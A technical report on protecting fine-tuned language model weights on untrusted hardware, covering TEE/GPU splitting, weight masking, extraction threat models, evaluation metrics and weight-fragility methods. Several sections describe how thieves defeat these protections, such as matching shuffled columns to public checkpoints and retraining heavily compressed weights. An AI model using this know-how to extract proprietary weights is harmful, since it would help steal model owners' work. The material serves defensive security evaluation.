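# Security-utility trade-offs in protecting language model weights on untrusted hardware

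## Running a private model on someone else's hardware

A large language model is a program that produces text by passing its input through billions of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. Training the model to set these numbers is expensive. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model, change it and pass it on without paying the company that trained it. Many developers therefore keep their weights on their own servers and sell access through a query interface.

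That arrangement no longer works when the model has to run somewhere else. Suppose a company takes an openly published model (a public checkpoint), trains it further on private records of loan applications (fine-tuning), and sells the result to a bank. The bank does not want to send its customers' files to an outside server, so the company ships the model to the bank's own machine. Security researchers call the shipped model the victim model, because it is the one a thief would want, and the bank's machine untrusted hardware, because its owner can read its memory. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies this relationship between an AI provider and a user, and gives financial institutions as an example of the user. The company can make the model harder to copy, but the known methods tend to make it less accurate, slower, harder for the customer to adapt, or more demanding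 of memory. The company has to decide how much of these drawbacks to accept for a given level of protection.

Companies risk running private models on hardware they don't control for several reasons. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) notes that some businesses will not let confidential data leave the building, that cars and robots cannot wait for a remote server, and that phones now have chips fast enough to run a model. On-premise equipment made up 15.9% of global AI infrastructure spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited in *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026). Some of that money pays for running freely available models, whose weights don't need protection.

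Renting hardware creates the same exposure. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) notes that an administrator with root privileges in a cloud data centre can inspect system memory and take the weights. *ObfuscaTune* (2024) describes a three-party version, in which a cloud provider does its job correctly but tries to learn what it can about one client's model and another client's data.

Encrypting the model file gives little protection, because the machine has to decrypt the weights before computing with them, and an attacker can then read them from memory. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about phones and cites an earlier study in which most mobile apps left their models unprotected. Homomorphic encryption allows computing on encrypted data, but Saini and colleagues judge it often too slow for a language model that has to answer quickly. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues,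 2024) therefore calls for a defence that keeps working after someone has physically copied the model and withstands inspection while the model runs.

### What there is to steal from an open model

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, define open-weight models as those whose weights are publicly available to download. These weights are not secret, so they need no protection from theft. Copies spread quickly, and nobody can recall them. NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, points out that removing the file from a hosting site does not stop people who already downloaded it from sharing it.

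Unlike the open model it is based on, a private fine-tune has weights that only the company holds. An owner can also distribute the file in altered form, so that customers can run the model without holding the original numbers. In *Taylor Unswift*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) do this by replacing some of the weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates the original calculation.

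Starting from a public checkpoint saves the company most of the cost of training. It gives the thief the same head start, because fine-tuning changes a model surprisingly little. *BitDelta* (2024) reports that the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base compresses to about one bit per weight, with good performance across many model families. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) applies the same idea to storing many fine-tuned models beside one shared base, with the approximation

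W_f ≈ W_b + v ⊙ B

Here W_f is a matrix of fine-tuned weights and W_b is the matching matrix from the base model. Each entry of B is +1 or −1, and v contains one scale factor for each row or column. For a model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each, the full file takes 16 gigabytes and the signs in B take about one. A thief who downloads the base model therefore needs to steal only about one more gigabyte, which encodes the fine-tuning the company paid for.

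A thief can also compare the company's disguised weights with the public checkpoint. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang and colleagues treat each column of a weight matrix as an arrow and measure how far fine-tuning turns it by cosine distance, which is 0 for arrows pointing the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles. Over three models and four datasets, a fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 from its public original, while the second-closest public column was 0.80 away. If the company disguises the columns by shuffling them, a thief can therefore match almost any column to its original and undo the shuffle. The thief first has to know which checkpoint the company used, but fingerprinting techniques exist for identifying it.

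### Linear layers

Almost all the private weights are in a model's linear layers. A linear layer takes a matrix of inputs X, with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W:

Y = XW

If X has l rows and n columns and W is n by n, multiplying X by W takes about n²l multiplications. The transformer, the standard design for language models, stacks many blocks, each with several linear layers. Some of these layers prepare the inputs to attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, and others process the result.

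These products also take up most of the computing. According to the figures in *Game of Arrows*, linear layers account for about 66% of a transformer's operations, and the products between tokens inside attention for about 25%. The rest, such as normalisation and activation functions, comes to less than 8%. The attention share rises with longer texts because the number of operations grows with the square of the number of tokens. But the attention products involve only intermediate values and no stored weights, so exposing them reveals less.

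This overlap causes most of the difficulty, because the part that most needs hiding also takes the most computation. If the secret were in the computationally light 8%, the company could hide that part and let the customer's hardware run the rest in the open.

### Splitting the work between a TEE and a GPU

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that keeps selected code and data out of reach of the rest of the machine, including the operating system and whoever administers it. Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone are common examples. TrustZone, which is widespread on phones, marks regions of memory as secure and blocks ordinary software from reading them. If a company could run its whole model inside a TEE, the machine's owner would see only the model's inputs and outputs.

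Running a model inside a TEE is slow because most TEEs use a machine's central processor, which multiplies matrices far more slowly than a graphics processor (GPU) or a phone's neural processing unit. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, inside TrustZone on a small development board. The central processor took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt before it could start replying. Starting the software, setting aside memory, and loading and decrypting the weights added only 11.6 seconds. The board's neural processing unit read prompts 12.5 times faster, which would cut the 164 seconds to about 13. The lack of an accelerator therefore accounts for most of the wait, and the isolation itself for much less. Memory is also limited. The weights took 8 gigabytes even after compression to 8 bits each, and ordinary smartphones have at most 24 gigabytes.

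Others report slowdowns on the same scale. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2023) reports that a fully shielded neural network can take up to 50 times as long to run, and *LoRO* (Xiong, 2025) reports 112 times as long for language models. These figures come from different models and machines, so they do not show a trend, but few customers would accept any of these slowdowns. Some recent Nvidia server GPUs have built-in isolation, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) notes that much of the hardware now in use lacks it.

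The usual compromise is to split the work between a trusted execution environment (TEE) and an ordinary GPU, whose memory the machine's owner can read. The TEE holds the secrets and runs the operations that need little compute, while the GPU does the large matrix multiplications.

Some designs leave the public weights on the GPU and keep the private additions in the TEE. These additions can be LoRA adapters, small matrices that fine-tuning adds to an unchanged base model. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that holding every adapter in the TEE wastes a lot of time passing data between the TEE and the GPU.

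Other designs disguise the private weights before sending them to the GPU. Saini and colleagues describe the general pattern as mask, offload, restore. In the notation of *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), the TEE releases disguised weights W̃ = O(W), the GPU computes XW̃, and the TEE applies a recovery step R such that R(XW̃) = XW. The customer gets exactly the answer the original weights would have given.

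Disguising the weights by adding a secret random number to each one saves the TEE no work. If M is the matrix of random numbers, the GPU receives W̃ = W + M and returns XW + XM, and the TEE has to subtract XM. Since M is as large as W, computing XM takes as long as computing XW. A practical mask needs some structure that lets the TEE remove its effect with little computation. Reordering or rescaling the columns of the result, for example, takes about nl operations instead of n²l, which is 4,096 times fewer at the width of Llama-3-8B. But an attacker can also look for the mask's structure.

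### The usual attacker

Most research on these systems assumes roughly the same attacker, who controls the device and can read everything outside the TEE by scanning memory, unpacking the installed files or monitoring the connections between chips. The attacker knows the model's architecture and has the public checkpoint. They can also query the model like any other customer and use the answers to label some task data of their own, usually less than 1% of the amount in the original training set. Saini and colleagues further assume that the attacker knows every detail of the protection scheme except the secret keys in the TEE.

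The studies differ in what they assume the attacker can do. Zhou and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" device owner, who runs the system as intended and only watches. This attacker keeps a record each time the TEE changes its keys, and so collects several differently disguised copies of the same weights. Saini and colleagues' attacker can also alter the messages between the TEE and the GPU. Both groups assume the TEE itself is secure and exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. A defence can therefore do well in these studies and still fail on a real machine whose TEE leaks through such channels.

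The defender tries to turn a white-box attack, in which the thief can see the weights, into a black-box attack, in which the thief can only query the model. This does not make copying impossible, and *Game of Arrows* justifies that limit by pointing out that people could still query the model if it ran on the company's own server. Zhang and colleagues make the black-box case stricter by assuming that the model returns only a label, such as "approve" or "decline", as it did in all 24 popular Android apps they checked. The assumption fits a chatbot less well, because a model that writes whole paragraphs reveals much more with each answer.

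Researchers call a thief's copy of a model a surrogate. A thief can make one by parameter extraction, which recovers the weights exactly or closely enough to run a working copy, or by distillation, which trains a new model on the victim model's answers without access to its weights. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "model extraction" for any attack that replicates a model's functionality, so readers have to check how a given paper uses the term.

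The distinction matters because the two attacks call for different defences. A thief can train on the model's answers even if the weights are hidden, and adding noise to those answers does not stop anyone from reading the weights in memory. Distillation also takes more work. Zhang and colleagues estimate that black-box copying usually takes tens of thousands of queries and gives an inaccurate result, whereas a thief who can see the weights needs hardly any queries. Many attacks on partly protected models combine the two methods by recovering what they can from the exposed weights, then training briefly on the victim model's answers to make up for the rest.

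A thief can also use stolen weights as the starting point for applications other than the one the company sold. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) discusses this as "foundational capability stealing". The loss is serious when the base model is also private. It matters less for the bank's loan model, because the thief could have downloaded that model's general abilities for free.

### What a defender can spend

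A company can give up some accuracy, speed, memory or adaptability to protect its model. Adaptability is the customer's freedom to adjust the model to their own needs. The company's utility budget is the most it will give up. *ObfuscaTune* also lists communication between machines, but this can count towards speed because the customer experiences it mainly as delay.

Some defences significantly reduce a model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues left eNNclave, a 2020 scheme, out of their tests for this reason. Memory use matters most on small devices, where a model that occupies secure memory leaves less for everything else.

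How much slowdown is acceptable depends on what the customer uses the model for. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* gives response targets for a hospital that runs four language model services. With models of 7 or 8 billion weights, each reply should begin within one or two seconds. After that, the patient triage service should produce a new token at least every 200 milliseconds, and the other three services every 50 or 100 milliseconds. In *Taylor Unswift*, Wang and colleagues measured Llama-3-8B at 31 milliseconds per token without protection and 134 with it, at a setting that left average accuracy on four benchmarks unchanged at 0.440. The protected model would be fast enough for triage but too slow for the other three services, though this comparison is rough because the two papers used different machines and workloads.

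The same defence also prevents customers from adapting a model with LoRA, which requires the original weights that the altered file does not contain. Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage because it keeps unauthorised users from repurposing the model. But a hospital that wanted to tune one model separately for triage and for record-keeping would have a reason to buy a different model.

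## How to measure what a defence costs and what it protects

A company comparing defences needs to know what its customers lose and what a thief can still get. It can measure both in five steps, using the same task and test questions throughout.

1. Measure customers' accuracy with the original model, then with the protected one.
2. Measure the added delay and the secure memory that the defence takes up.
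3. Give an attacker the unprotected weights and measure the accuracy of their surrogate. This is the white-box ceiling.
4. Give an attacker only the public checkpoint and a little task data, and measure again. This is the black-box floor.
5. Give an attacker the same task data plus everything visible on the protected machine. Try several attacks and keep the most accurate surrogate.

### The cost to customers

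A model's accuracy can stay the same while its answers change. If two models each get 90% of a bank's loan decisions right but make their mistakes on different applications, they disagree on 20% of the applications. *MISLEADER* (2025), which proposes a defence against copying through queries, therefore offers a useful second measure in how often the defended model agrees with the original. Designs that mask the weights and restore the exact result should agree every time, so their customers face added delay and memory use instead of changed answers.

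Zhang and colleagues estimate delay from the share of a model's additions and multiplications that run inside the TEE. This share is the same on any machine, and delay rose with it in their tests on Intel SGX, but it leaves out the time spent moving data. Zhou and colleagues timed one block of BERT-Base, an older language model with 110 million weights, under a masking scheme called ArrowCloak. Of the block's 923 milliseconds, the GPU's multiplications took 6, moving data between the TEE and the GPU took 390, and removing the mask took 461. Their prototype ran Python inside the TEE, so a commercial product might be much faster. In *Game of Arrows*, which introduced ArrowCloak, Wang and colleagues used different software and found that data transfer took 20% of the time, compared with 42% in Zhou and colleagues' prototype.

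The reported slowdown also depends on the baseline. Wang and colleagues ran GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, in 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak. Running the whole model inside the TEE took 23.3 seconds, and splitting the work without disguising the weights took 4.3 seconds. ArrowCloak is therefore 3.6 times faster than full shielding and 47% slower than the undisguised split. A customer who could run an open model on an ordinary GPU would want a third comparison, with a GPU running without a TEE.

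Secure memory use needs to be measured separately because masks that hide the same matrix can differ greatly in size. At BERT-Base's width, recording how the company shuffled the columns of one square matrix takes 768 numbers, while a mask that adds a random number to every weight takes 589,824.

### The ceiling and the floor

Zhou and colleagues measured the ceiling and the floor for ten combinations of model and task, using three language models and one image model. For the ceiling, they fine-tuned the stolen weights on no more than 1% of the original training data, which gave an average of 91.11%. For the floor, they fine-tuned the public checkpoint on the same data, which gave an average of 62.51%.

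Hiding the weights can protect at most the difference, 28.6 percentage points, because a thief who never opens the customer's machine can already build a surrogate that scores 62.51%. Differences of a fraction of a point mean little, since these averages come from one run per combination and a few surrogates built from masked weights scored slightly above the ceiling.

Zhou and colleagues measure an attack's success by dividing the surrogate's accuracy by the floor. A ratio of 1.00 means the surrogate is no better than one built without the weights, and the ceiling averages 1.46. A drawback of this ratio is that its maximum varies from case to case. One of their tasks, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On this task, complete theft gives a ratio of 1.26 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer open model, and 1.85 for BERT-Base. For BERT-Base, a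 ratio of 1.26 would mean the surrogate's accuracy was about 58%, much closer to the floor of 46% than to the ceiling of 85%.

A measure that always runs from 0 at the ceiling to 1 at the floor is easier to compare:

protected share = (ceiling − surrogate) / (ceiling − floor)

This formula is introduced here for comparison and does not come from the papers. Suppose the best attack yields an 85% surrogate against the weaker of two hypothetical defences and a 70% surrogate against the stronger. Using the averages above, the weaker defence's protected share would be (91.11 − 85) / 28.6, or 21%, and the stronger's would be (91.11 − 70) / 28.6, or 74%.

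### How good a copy counts as theft

Zhou and colleagues define a successful theft through a security game, a device from cryptography that fixes what the attacker receives and what counts as winning. The attacker is the usual device owner, who sees everything outside the TEE. The game limits how much labelled task data and how many differently disguised copies of the weights they can collect. From this they build a surrogate, and they win if

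accuracy of surrogate ≥ accuracy of victim − δ

For classification tasks, Zhou and colleagues set δ to 0.05, or five percentage points. If the victim model scores 91.11%, the attacker needs at least 86.11%.

Both invented defences pass this test, even though the weaker one protects only 21% of the gap. With these averages, any defence that protects more than 17.5% of the gap would pass. The test also doesn't work when the public checkpoint is good enough to put the floor within five points of the victim's accuracy, because the attacker then wins without using the disguised weights.

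Zhang and colleagues instead look for the configuration with the lowest overhead that keeps the surrogate within some margin Δ of the floor, where the defender chooses Δ. With a margin of five points, the surrogate could score no more than 67.51%, so both invented defences would fail. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a similar game for copying through queries, in which the attacker wins by exceeding a threshold chosen for each task. Yet it calls a defence successful only if the attacker's advantage falls towards zero. A company therefore has to decide how good a copy it can tolerate before it can learn much from a claim that a defence "works".

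The amount of computation that must run in the TEE to meet a chosen threshold is also hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the success of attacks on AlexNet, an early image recognition model, to the floor by moving its last layers into the TEE. They had to move the entire model for two image datasets, while 39.44% of the computation was enough for two others. They found no way to determine the amount needed without running the attacks.

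A security game covers every attack that a computer could finish in a reasonable time, but researchers can try only a few. Experiments can therefore show that a defence fails but not that it is secure, because a better attack might succeed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their new defence, which they tested only against an attack they had designed for older schemes.

### When the price exceeds the benefit

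Suppose the two invented defences also make the product less accurate for paying customers. Without a defence, the thief's copy would be 91.11% accurate. The weaker defence lowers that by 6.11 percentage points and the stronger by 21.11. If theft were certain, and the company cared equally about reducing the thief's accuracy and preserving its customers', each defence would be worth using as long as customers lost fewer points than the thief.

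Customers lose accuracy whether or not anyone tries to steal the model. The expected benefit of the defence is the accuracy a thief would lose multiplied by the chance of theft. The defence therefore breaks even when the chance of theft equals the customers' loss divided by the thief's loss.

| Points customers lose | Customers' accuracy | Break-even chance of theft, weaker defence | Break-even chance of theft, stronger defence |
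|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.11% | 16% | 5% |
| 3 | 88.11% | 49% | 14% |
| 10 | 81.11% | never | 47% |

If the stronger defence lowers the product's accuracy by one point, it is worth using even if the company thinks theft is fairly unlikely. If the weaker defence lowers accuracy by three points, it is worth using only if theft is about as likely as not. At ten points, the weaker defence does more harm than good, because the thief's copy, at 85% accuracy, is more accurate than the company's own product. Even a perfect defence, which held the thief's copy to the floor, would justify a ten-point loss only if the chance of theft were at least 35%.

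These results depend on giving equal weight to the customers' loss of accuracy and the thief's. A company might care more about the thief's accuracy if the thief would sell the copy to the same customers. If a wrong answer could hurt a patient, the customers' loss should count for more.

None of the studies discussed here gives a figure for how much lost accuracy or added delay companies accept in return for protecting their weights. The hospital's response targets in *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* come closest, but they only limit total delay and do not show how much of it the hospital would accept for the model owner's security.

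### How tests can overstate protection

The easiest way to make a masking scheme look secure is to test it against a thief who copies the masked weights and trains them on a little task data without trying to remove the mask. Wang and colleagues note that earlier papers commonly used this test. When Wang's team ran it on five schemes, the surrogates averaged 0.64 times the floor. An attack that compared the masked weights with the public checkpoint reached 1.67 times the floor, almost the ceiling of 1.70.

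The naive test gives such low scores because scrambled weights are a worse starting point for training than the public checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues got surrogates that scored about 40% this way, far below their floor of 62.51%, so the formula above would give a protected share of 179%. Any result well over 100% suggests a poor attack, since a thief could do better by discarding the stolen weights and starting from the public checkpoint.

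Averages can hide the same problem. Against Zhou and colleagues' own defence, the surrogate averaged 62.23% over nine combinations of model and task, almost exactly the average floor. In four of the nine, it scored below the floor. A thief who used the public checkpoint in those four cases and the stolen weights in the other five would average 65.6%, about three points above the average floor. The gap was largest for the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on SST-2, a task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, where the surrogate scored 66.94% against a floor of 51.17%.

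That floor is suspicious, because guessing would score about 50%. One percent of the SST-2 training data is about 670 labelled examples, and a more skilful attacker might learn much more from them. A floor that is too low exaggerates the gap, and so the value of any defence.

Floors also vary between studies that appear to use the same set-up. For the image model ViT-Base on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of picture, *Game of Arrows* by Wang and colleagues reports a floor of 44.08%, and a later study by Zhou and colleagues reports 68.44%. Both limited the attacker to about 1% of the training data. A surrogate that scored 60% would be well above the first floor but well below the second. For BERT-Base on MNLI, *Game of Arrows* reports the higher floor, at 56.48% compared with 45.80% in the later study. Protected shares from different papers are therefore not comparable unless someone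 reruns the attacks under the same conditions.

The 1% limit may also be too generous to the defender. A rival lender that wanted the bank's loan model could have years of its own loan records. Wang and colleagues varied the attacker's data from 1% to 50% of the original training set and found that attacks on ArrowCloak stayed at about 1.10 times the black-box result on average. Testing a range is better than testing a single amount of data, but the ratio can stay the same while the attack's surrogate and the black-box surrogate both become good enough to sell.

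More data does not always make the thief's surrogate model more accurate, at least when the thief learns only from the victim's answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared four such attacks at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. With more queries, one attack barely changed in accuracy, another improved slightly, and the other two got worse. Since a thief can discard data that makes the surrogate worse, a fair test includes several query budgets and uses the thief's best result.

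Most of the figures above come from classification, where the model picks one answer from a fixed list. They are useful for judging a loan model that approves or declines, but much less so for a general assistant. Liu and colleagues tested broader abilities by using the answers of a model with 70 billion weights to train one with 8 billion. Two of their attacks, SeqKD and Model Leeching, produced surrogates that both averaged about 61% over six tasks. Model Leeching's surrogate scored higher than SeqKD's on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects (63% to 59%), but lower on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (77% to 85%). A company that sold a maths tutor would care far more about the GSM8K result than the average.

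The comparison of attacks does not list the smaller model's accuracy before training. The scores can rank the attacks, but without that baseline they do not show how much ability each attack gained from the victim model.

Finally, a test can require a closer copy than the thief needs. Zhao and colleagues' survey defines fidelity as how closely a surrogate matches the victim. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Model Leeching had by far the lowest fidelity, scoring 0.073 on a measure of text similarity, while SeqKD scored 0.337. Yet Model Leeching's average accuracy was within a tenth of a point of the best attack. It trains on short answers picked out of the victim's replies, so its surrogate can learn to solve the same problems without writing like the victim. A defender who looked only at fidelity would think the attack had failed. Checking whether a thief recovered the exact weights is also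 too strict a test, since a surrogate with slightly different weights may work just as well.

### Better public models raise the floor

The floor is higher when the public checkpoint's general training covers more of the task, because the model then needs fewer private examples to do the task well. On MNLI, Zhou and colleagues report a floor of 45.80% for BERT-Base, 66.41% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 72.36% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The ceiling rose much less, from 84.67% for BERT-Base to 91.41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the gap that a defence could protect shrank from 39 points to 19.

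The pattern is less regular on the other language tasks. On SST-2, the floor was 58.20% for BERT-Base, 51.17% for the smaller Qwen model and 69.53% for the larger one. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, the floor stayed between 62% and 68%. Each combination was run only once, and the floors may partly reflect poor training, so these figures support a general tendency but not a precise rate.

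The company's model stays the same after it ships, but a thief can switch to a newer public checkpoint. Suppose the company sold a version of BERT-Base that scored 84.67% on MNLI. If the thief also starts from BERT-Base, the defence has 39 points of accuracy to protect. A thief who starts from Qwen2.5-1.5B can reach 72.36% with the same small share of task data, which leaves 12 points. If the defence lowers customers' accuracy by three points, that loss rises from 8% to 24% of what the defence could protect. The company should therefore measure the floor, the accuracy a thief can reach without the protected weights, again whenever a better public model appears, using the best checkpoint a thief could download at the time.

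## Releasing weights altered for everyone

The simplest way to protect a model would be to change its weights permanently before shipping it, for example by adding a small random number to every weight. Customers could run the altered model at full speed on an ordinary GPU without a TEE, but a thief who copied the file would get the same model as the customers.

### Why the thief does as well as the customer

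The case against permanent noise rests on three premises.

1. A customer can run the released file on an ordinary machine with accuracy A.
2. That accuracy depends on nothing outside the file, such as a key, a server or protected hardware.
3. A thief can copy the file exactly and run it on a similar machine.

The thief's surrogate therefore also has accuracy A. Noise can lower A, but it cannot make the thief's accuracy lower than the customer's. If noise lowers customers' accuracy by six percentage points, it lowers a thief's by at most six. By the earlier break-even calculation, which weighs both losses equally, the noise would break even only if theft were certain.

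A thief who repairs the file can end up with a more accurate model than a customer who runs it as delivered. If the company adds different random noise to each customer's file, thieves who average k copies reduce the noise by a factor of √k, so a hundred copies would turn 10% noise into 1%. Giving every customer the same noise prevents this, but a thief can still retrain the model to recover some of the lost accuracy.

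The first and third premises are hard to avoid, because the product has to work and the owner of untrusted hardware can read its memory. A company can reject the second by having a TEE remove the noise during each calculation, but then the file alone isn't enough to run the model. If the file has to work on its own, altering it can only help in other ways, perhaps by hiding the exact original weights, stopping a thief from modifying the copy, or making a free version less attractive than a paid one.

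### How much noise a language model tolerates

Engineers who compress models have measured how much error the weights can take. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values, and the rounding error acts much like added noise. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, derive an approximate formula for the damage:

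PPL(altered) ≈ PPL(original) + α₁t₁² + α₂t₂² + … + α_L t_L²

PPL is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For each of the L layers, t is the size of the error relative to the size of the weights, and α is a constant measuring how sensitive the model is to errors in that layer. Since α does not depend on what caused the error, the formula covers random noise as well as rounding. It holds only for small errors, where doubling the noise quadruples the rise in perplexity. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted perplexity well when weights were rounded to between 3 and 8 bits each.

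To estimate the noise from 4-bit rounding, suppose the weights in a layer follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation s, the size of a typical weight. Four bits allow 16 values. Spacing them evenly from −3s to +3s leaves 15 gaps of 0.4s each, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.2s. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, their root-mean-square size is 0.4s/√12, or about 11.5% of a typical weight. The same calculation for other bit widths, combined with the formula above, gives the following figures.

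| Bits per weight | Gap between allowed values | Typical error, relative to a typical weight | Predicted rise in perplexity, relative to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.024s | 0.7% | 0.003 times |
| 4 | 0.4s | 11.5% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.86s | 25% | 4.6 times |

Four-bit weights are now common. Jokar (2026) found them in leading models released in 2025 and 2026 (*Transforms for LLM Quantization*). If customers are happy with weights that are off by 11.5%, a thief will be happy with a copy with the same amount of noise.

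This comparison somewhat overstates how well models tolerate random noise, because developers often choose the rounding so that errors cancel out on sample inputs, or train the model to work with rounded weights. Malinovskii's team notes that plain rounding to the nearest value tends to lose a lot of accuracy below 8 bits. But that is partly because a few very large weights stretch the range and widen the gaps, which makes the error larger than in the calculation above. The team's own method, HIGGS, first transforms the weights to follow a bell curve. It doesn't use sample inputs to make errors cancel, yet at 3 to 4 bits a version of it can outperform methods that do.

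Tolerance also varies between models. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports, for each of five image classifiers, the smallest noise that lowered accuracy by at least ten points. Its standard deviation ranged from 0.001 for ResNet-50 to 0.02 for EfficientNet-B0. Some of that difference may reflect the size of the models' weights. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compress each language model until its prediction error has risen by a fixed acceptable amount. Among Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, those that scored higher on an estimate of complexity generally tolerated less compression. A company would therefore have to measure the effect of noise on its own model.

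Language models also tend to get worse gradually as noise increases, whereas switching off parts of the calculation tends to make them fail abruptly. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses noise proportional to each weight for this reason. A company that adds noise can therefore choose fairly precisely how much accuracy to give up, but a stolen copy loses the same amount.

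Retraining can repair much larger errors. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) severely compressed Qwen2-1.5B, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original. The table compares the retrained model's scores on the MMLU exam questions with those of AQLM, a compression method designed for running the compressed model directly. The second column is this report's rough estimate of the compression error. If weights were independent and followed a bell curve, storing them in R bits each would cause a typical error of at least 2^(−R) times a typical weight.

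| Bits per weight | Estimated minimum error | MMLU after retraining | MMLU with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | none | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| 2.03 | 24% | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| 1.15 | 45% | 54.9% | 23.5% |
| 0.58 | 67% | 48.4% | 24.1% |

Guessing would score about 25%. At 1.15 bits per weight, the AQLM model was useless, while the retrained one was within two points of the original. Random weights given the same training reached only 25.6%, so the retraining did not teach the model everything from scratch. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, recovered less well, though its retraining used only 50 million tokens. Its score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3.01 bits and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits.

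These results are a problem for permanent noise because a small amount barely affects a thief, while enough noise to ruin the file for customers may still leave a thief with weights worth repairing.

Retraining on public text might not restore what a model learned from private data. The cosine distance of 0.0006 in *Game of Arrows* means fine-tuning changed a column by about 3.5% of its length. Noise of 11.5% is about three times as large, but it may not cancel what the model learned because it points in random directions. If the noise did cancel it, the bank's loan model would become worse at judging loans. The bank could repair the model with its own loan records, but the bank owns the untrusted machine and may be the thief the company fears.

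### Hiding the exact weights

Noise stops a thief from recovering the original weights exactly, at least from a single file. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, call this goal weight-recovery security. A scheme meets it if no efficient attacker with the released file can produce weights within a small chosen distance of the originals, except with negligible probability.

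They consider this definition too weak to be a useful measure of real-world security. For example, if the chosen distance were half a percent of a typical weight, a company might meet the definition by adding 1% noise. The thief would fail to recover the weights but would still have a model that worked almost perfectly, because according to the linearity formula, the noise would raise perplexity by less than a hundredth as much as 4-bit rounding.

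### Making the weights fragile

A thief may want to modify a stolen model to hide its origin or use it for another task. Adding random noise to the weights is a poor way to prevent this, since Brown's team successfully retrained models with badly distorted weights. A company can instead rearrange the weights so that the model gives the same answers but stops working if anyone changes it further.

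Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth (2019) tried this on small networks in *MimosaNet*. They were concerned about thieves who slightly alter a network and then claim it as their own. If every alteration ruins the network, a thief has to leave the weights unchanged, so the owner can recognise them.

The method replaces some neurons with groups of neurons that have the same combined effect. It sets their weights by solving linear equations for solutions in which some weights are around a million times larger than others. It then adds pairs of deceptive neurons whose outputs cancel. For example, if one neuron in a pair contributes 1,000,000 and the other contributes −1,000,000, their total is zero. If someone changes one of these contributions by 1%, the total shifts by 10,000, which can outweigh the rest of the calculation.

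The researchers tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The original network was 98.4% accurate and lost no more than 0.2% with 5% noise added to its weights. The altered networks' accuracy began to drop at a noise level of about 10⁻⁷ and fell to 10%, the same as guessing, with less than 1% noise. Further training also reduced their accuracy unless the weights stayed, on average, within about 10⁻⁷ of their starting values.

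The team also tried to copy the hidden layers by training new networks on their inputs and outputs. With 9 extra neurons in the altered network, the best copies reached 64% to 71% accuracy, depending on their size. With 18 or more, they reached no more than 17%. A thief could instead train on the network's final answers, which the method leaves unchanged, so this test does not show that the whole network is hard to copy.

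Some of this carries over to language models. MimosaNet's method of splitting neurons relies on ReLU, a simple activation function that many language models do not use. But pairs of neurons with identical inputs and opposite outputs cancel under any activation function.

Numerical precision is a bigger obstacle. Language models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which rounding can change a value by up to 0.4%. That is tens of thousands of times the noise level at which MimosaNet's accuracy began to fall. Storing each weight in 32 bits would avoid most of this rounding, but customers would need twice as much memory for the weights as at 16 bits and eight times as much as at 4 bits.

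Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, achieved a similar effect in modern language models with a method called SpecDef. A weight matrix stretches its inputs more in some directions than in others. SpecDef greatly increases the largest stretches in a few layers and adds layers that reverse the increase. The model's answers stay almost the same, but ordinary training methods become unstable.

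The team altered five layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Even when they multiplied the largest stretches by a billion, scores on standard benchmarks changed by at most one point. Multiplying them by 10,000 made training fail within about ten steps at nearly every learning rate tested. The same factor made LoRA training fail on a 20-billion-weight model, but a factor of 1,000 did not reliably prevent it. Rounding or rescaling the altered weights also broke the model.

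However, Rosati's team also proved that an attacker who knows enough about the method can make the model trainable again, though doing so increases the model's size linearly. The protection may therefore stop casual modification, but a thief with enough skill and computing power can get past it.

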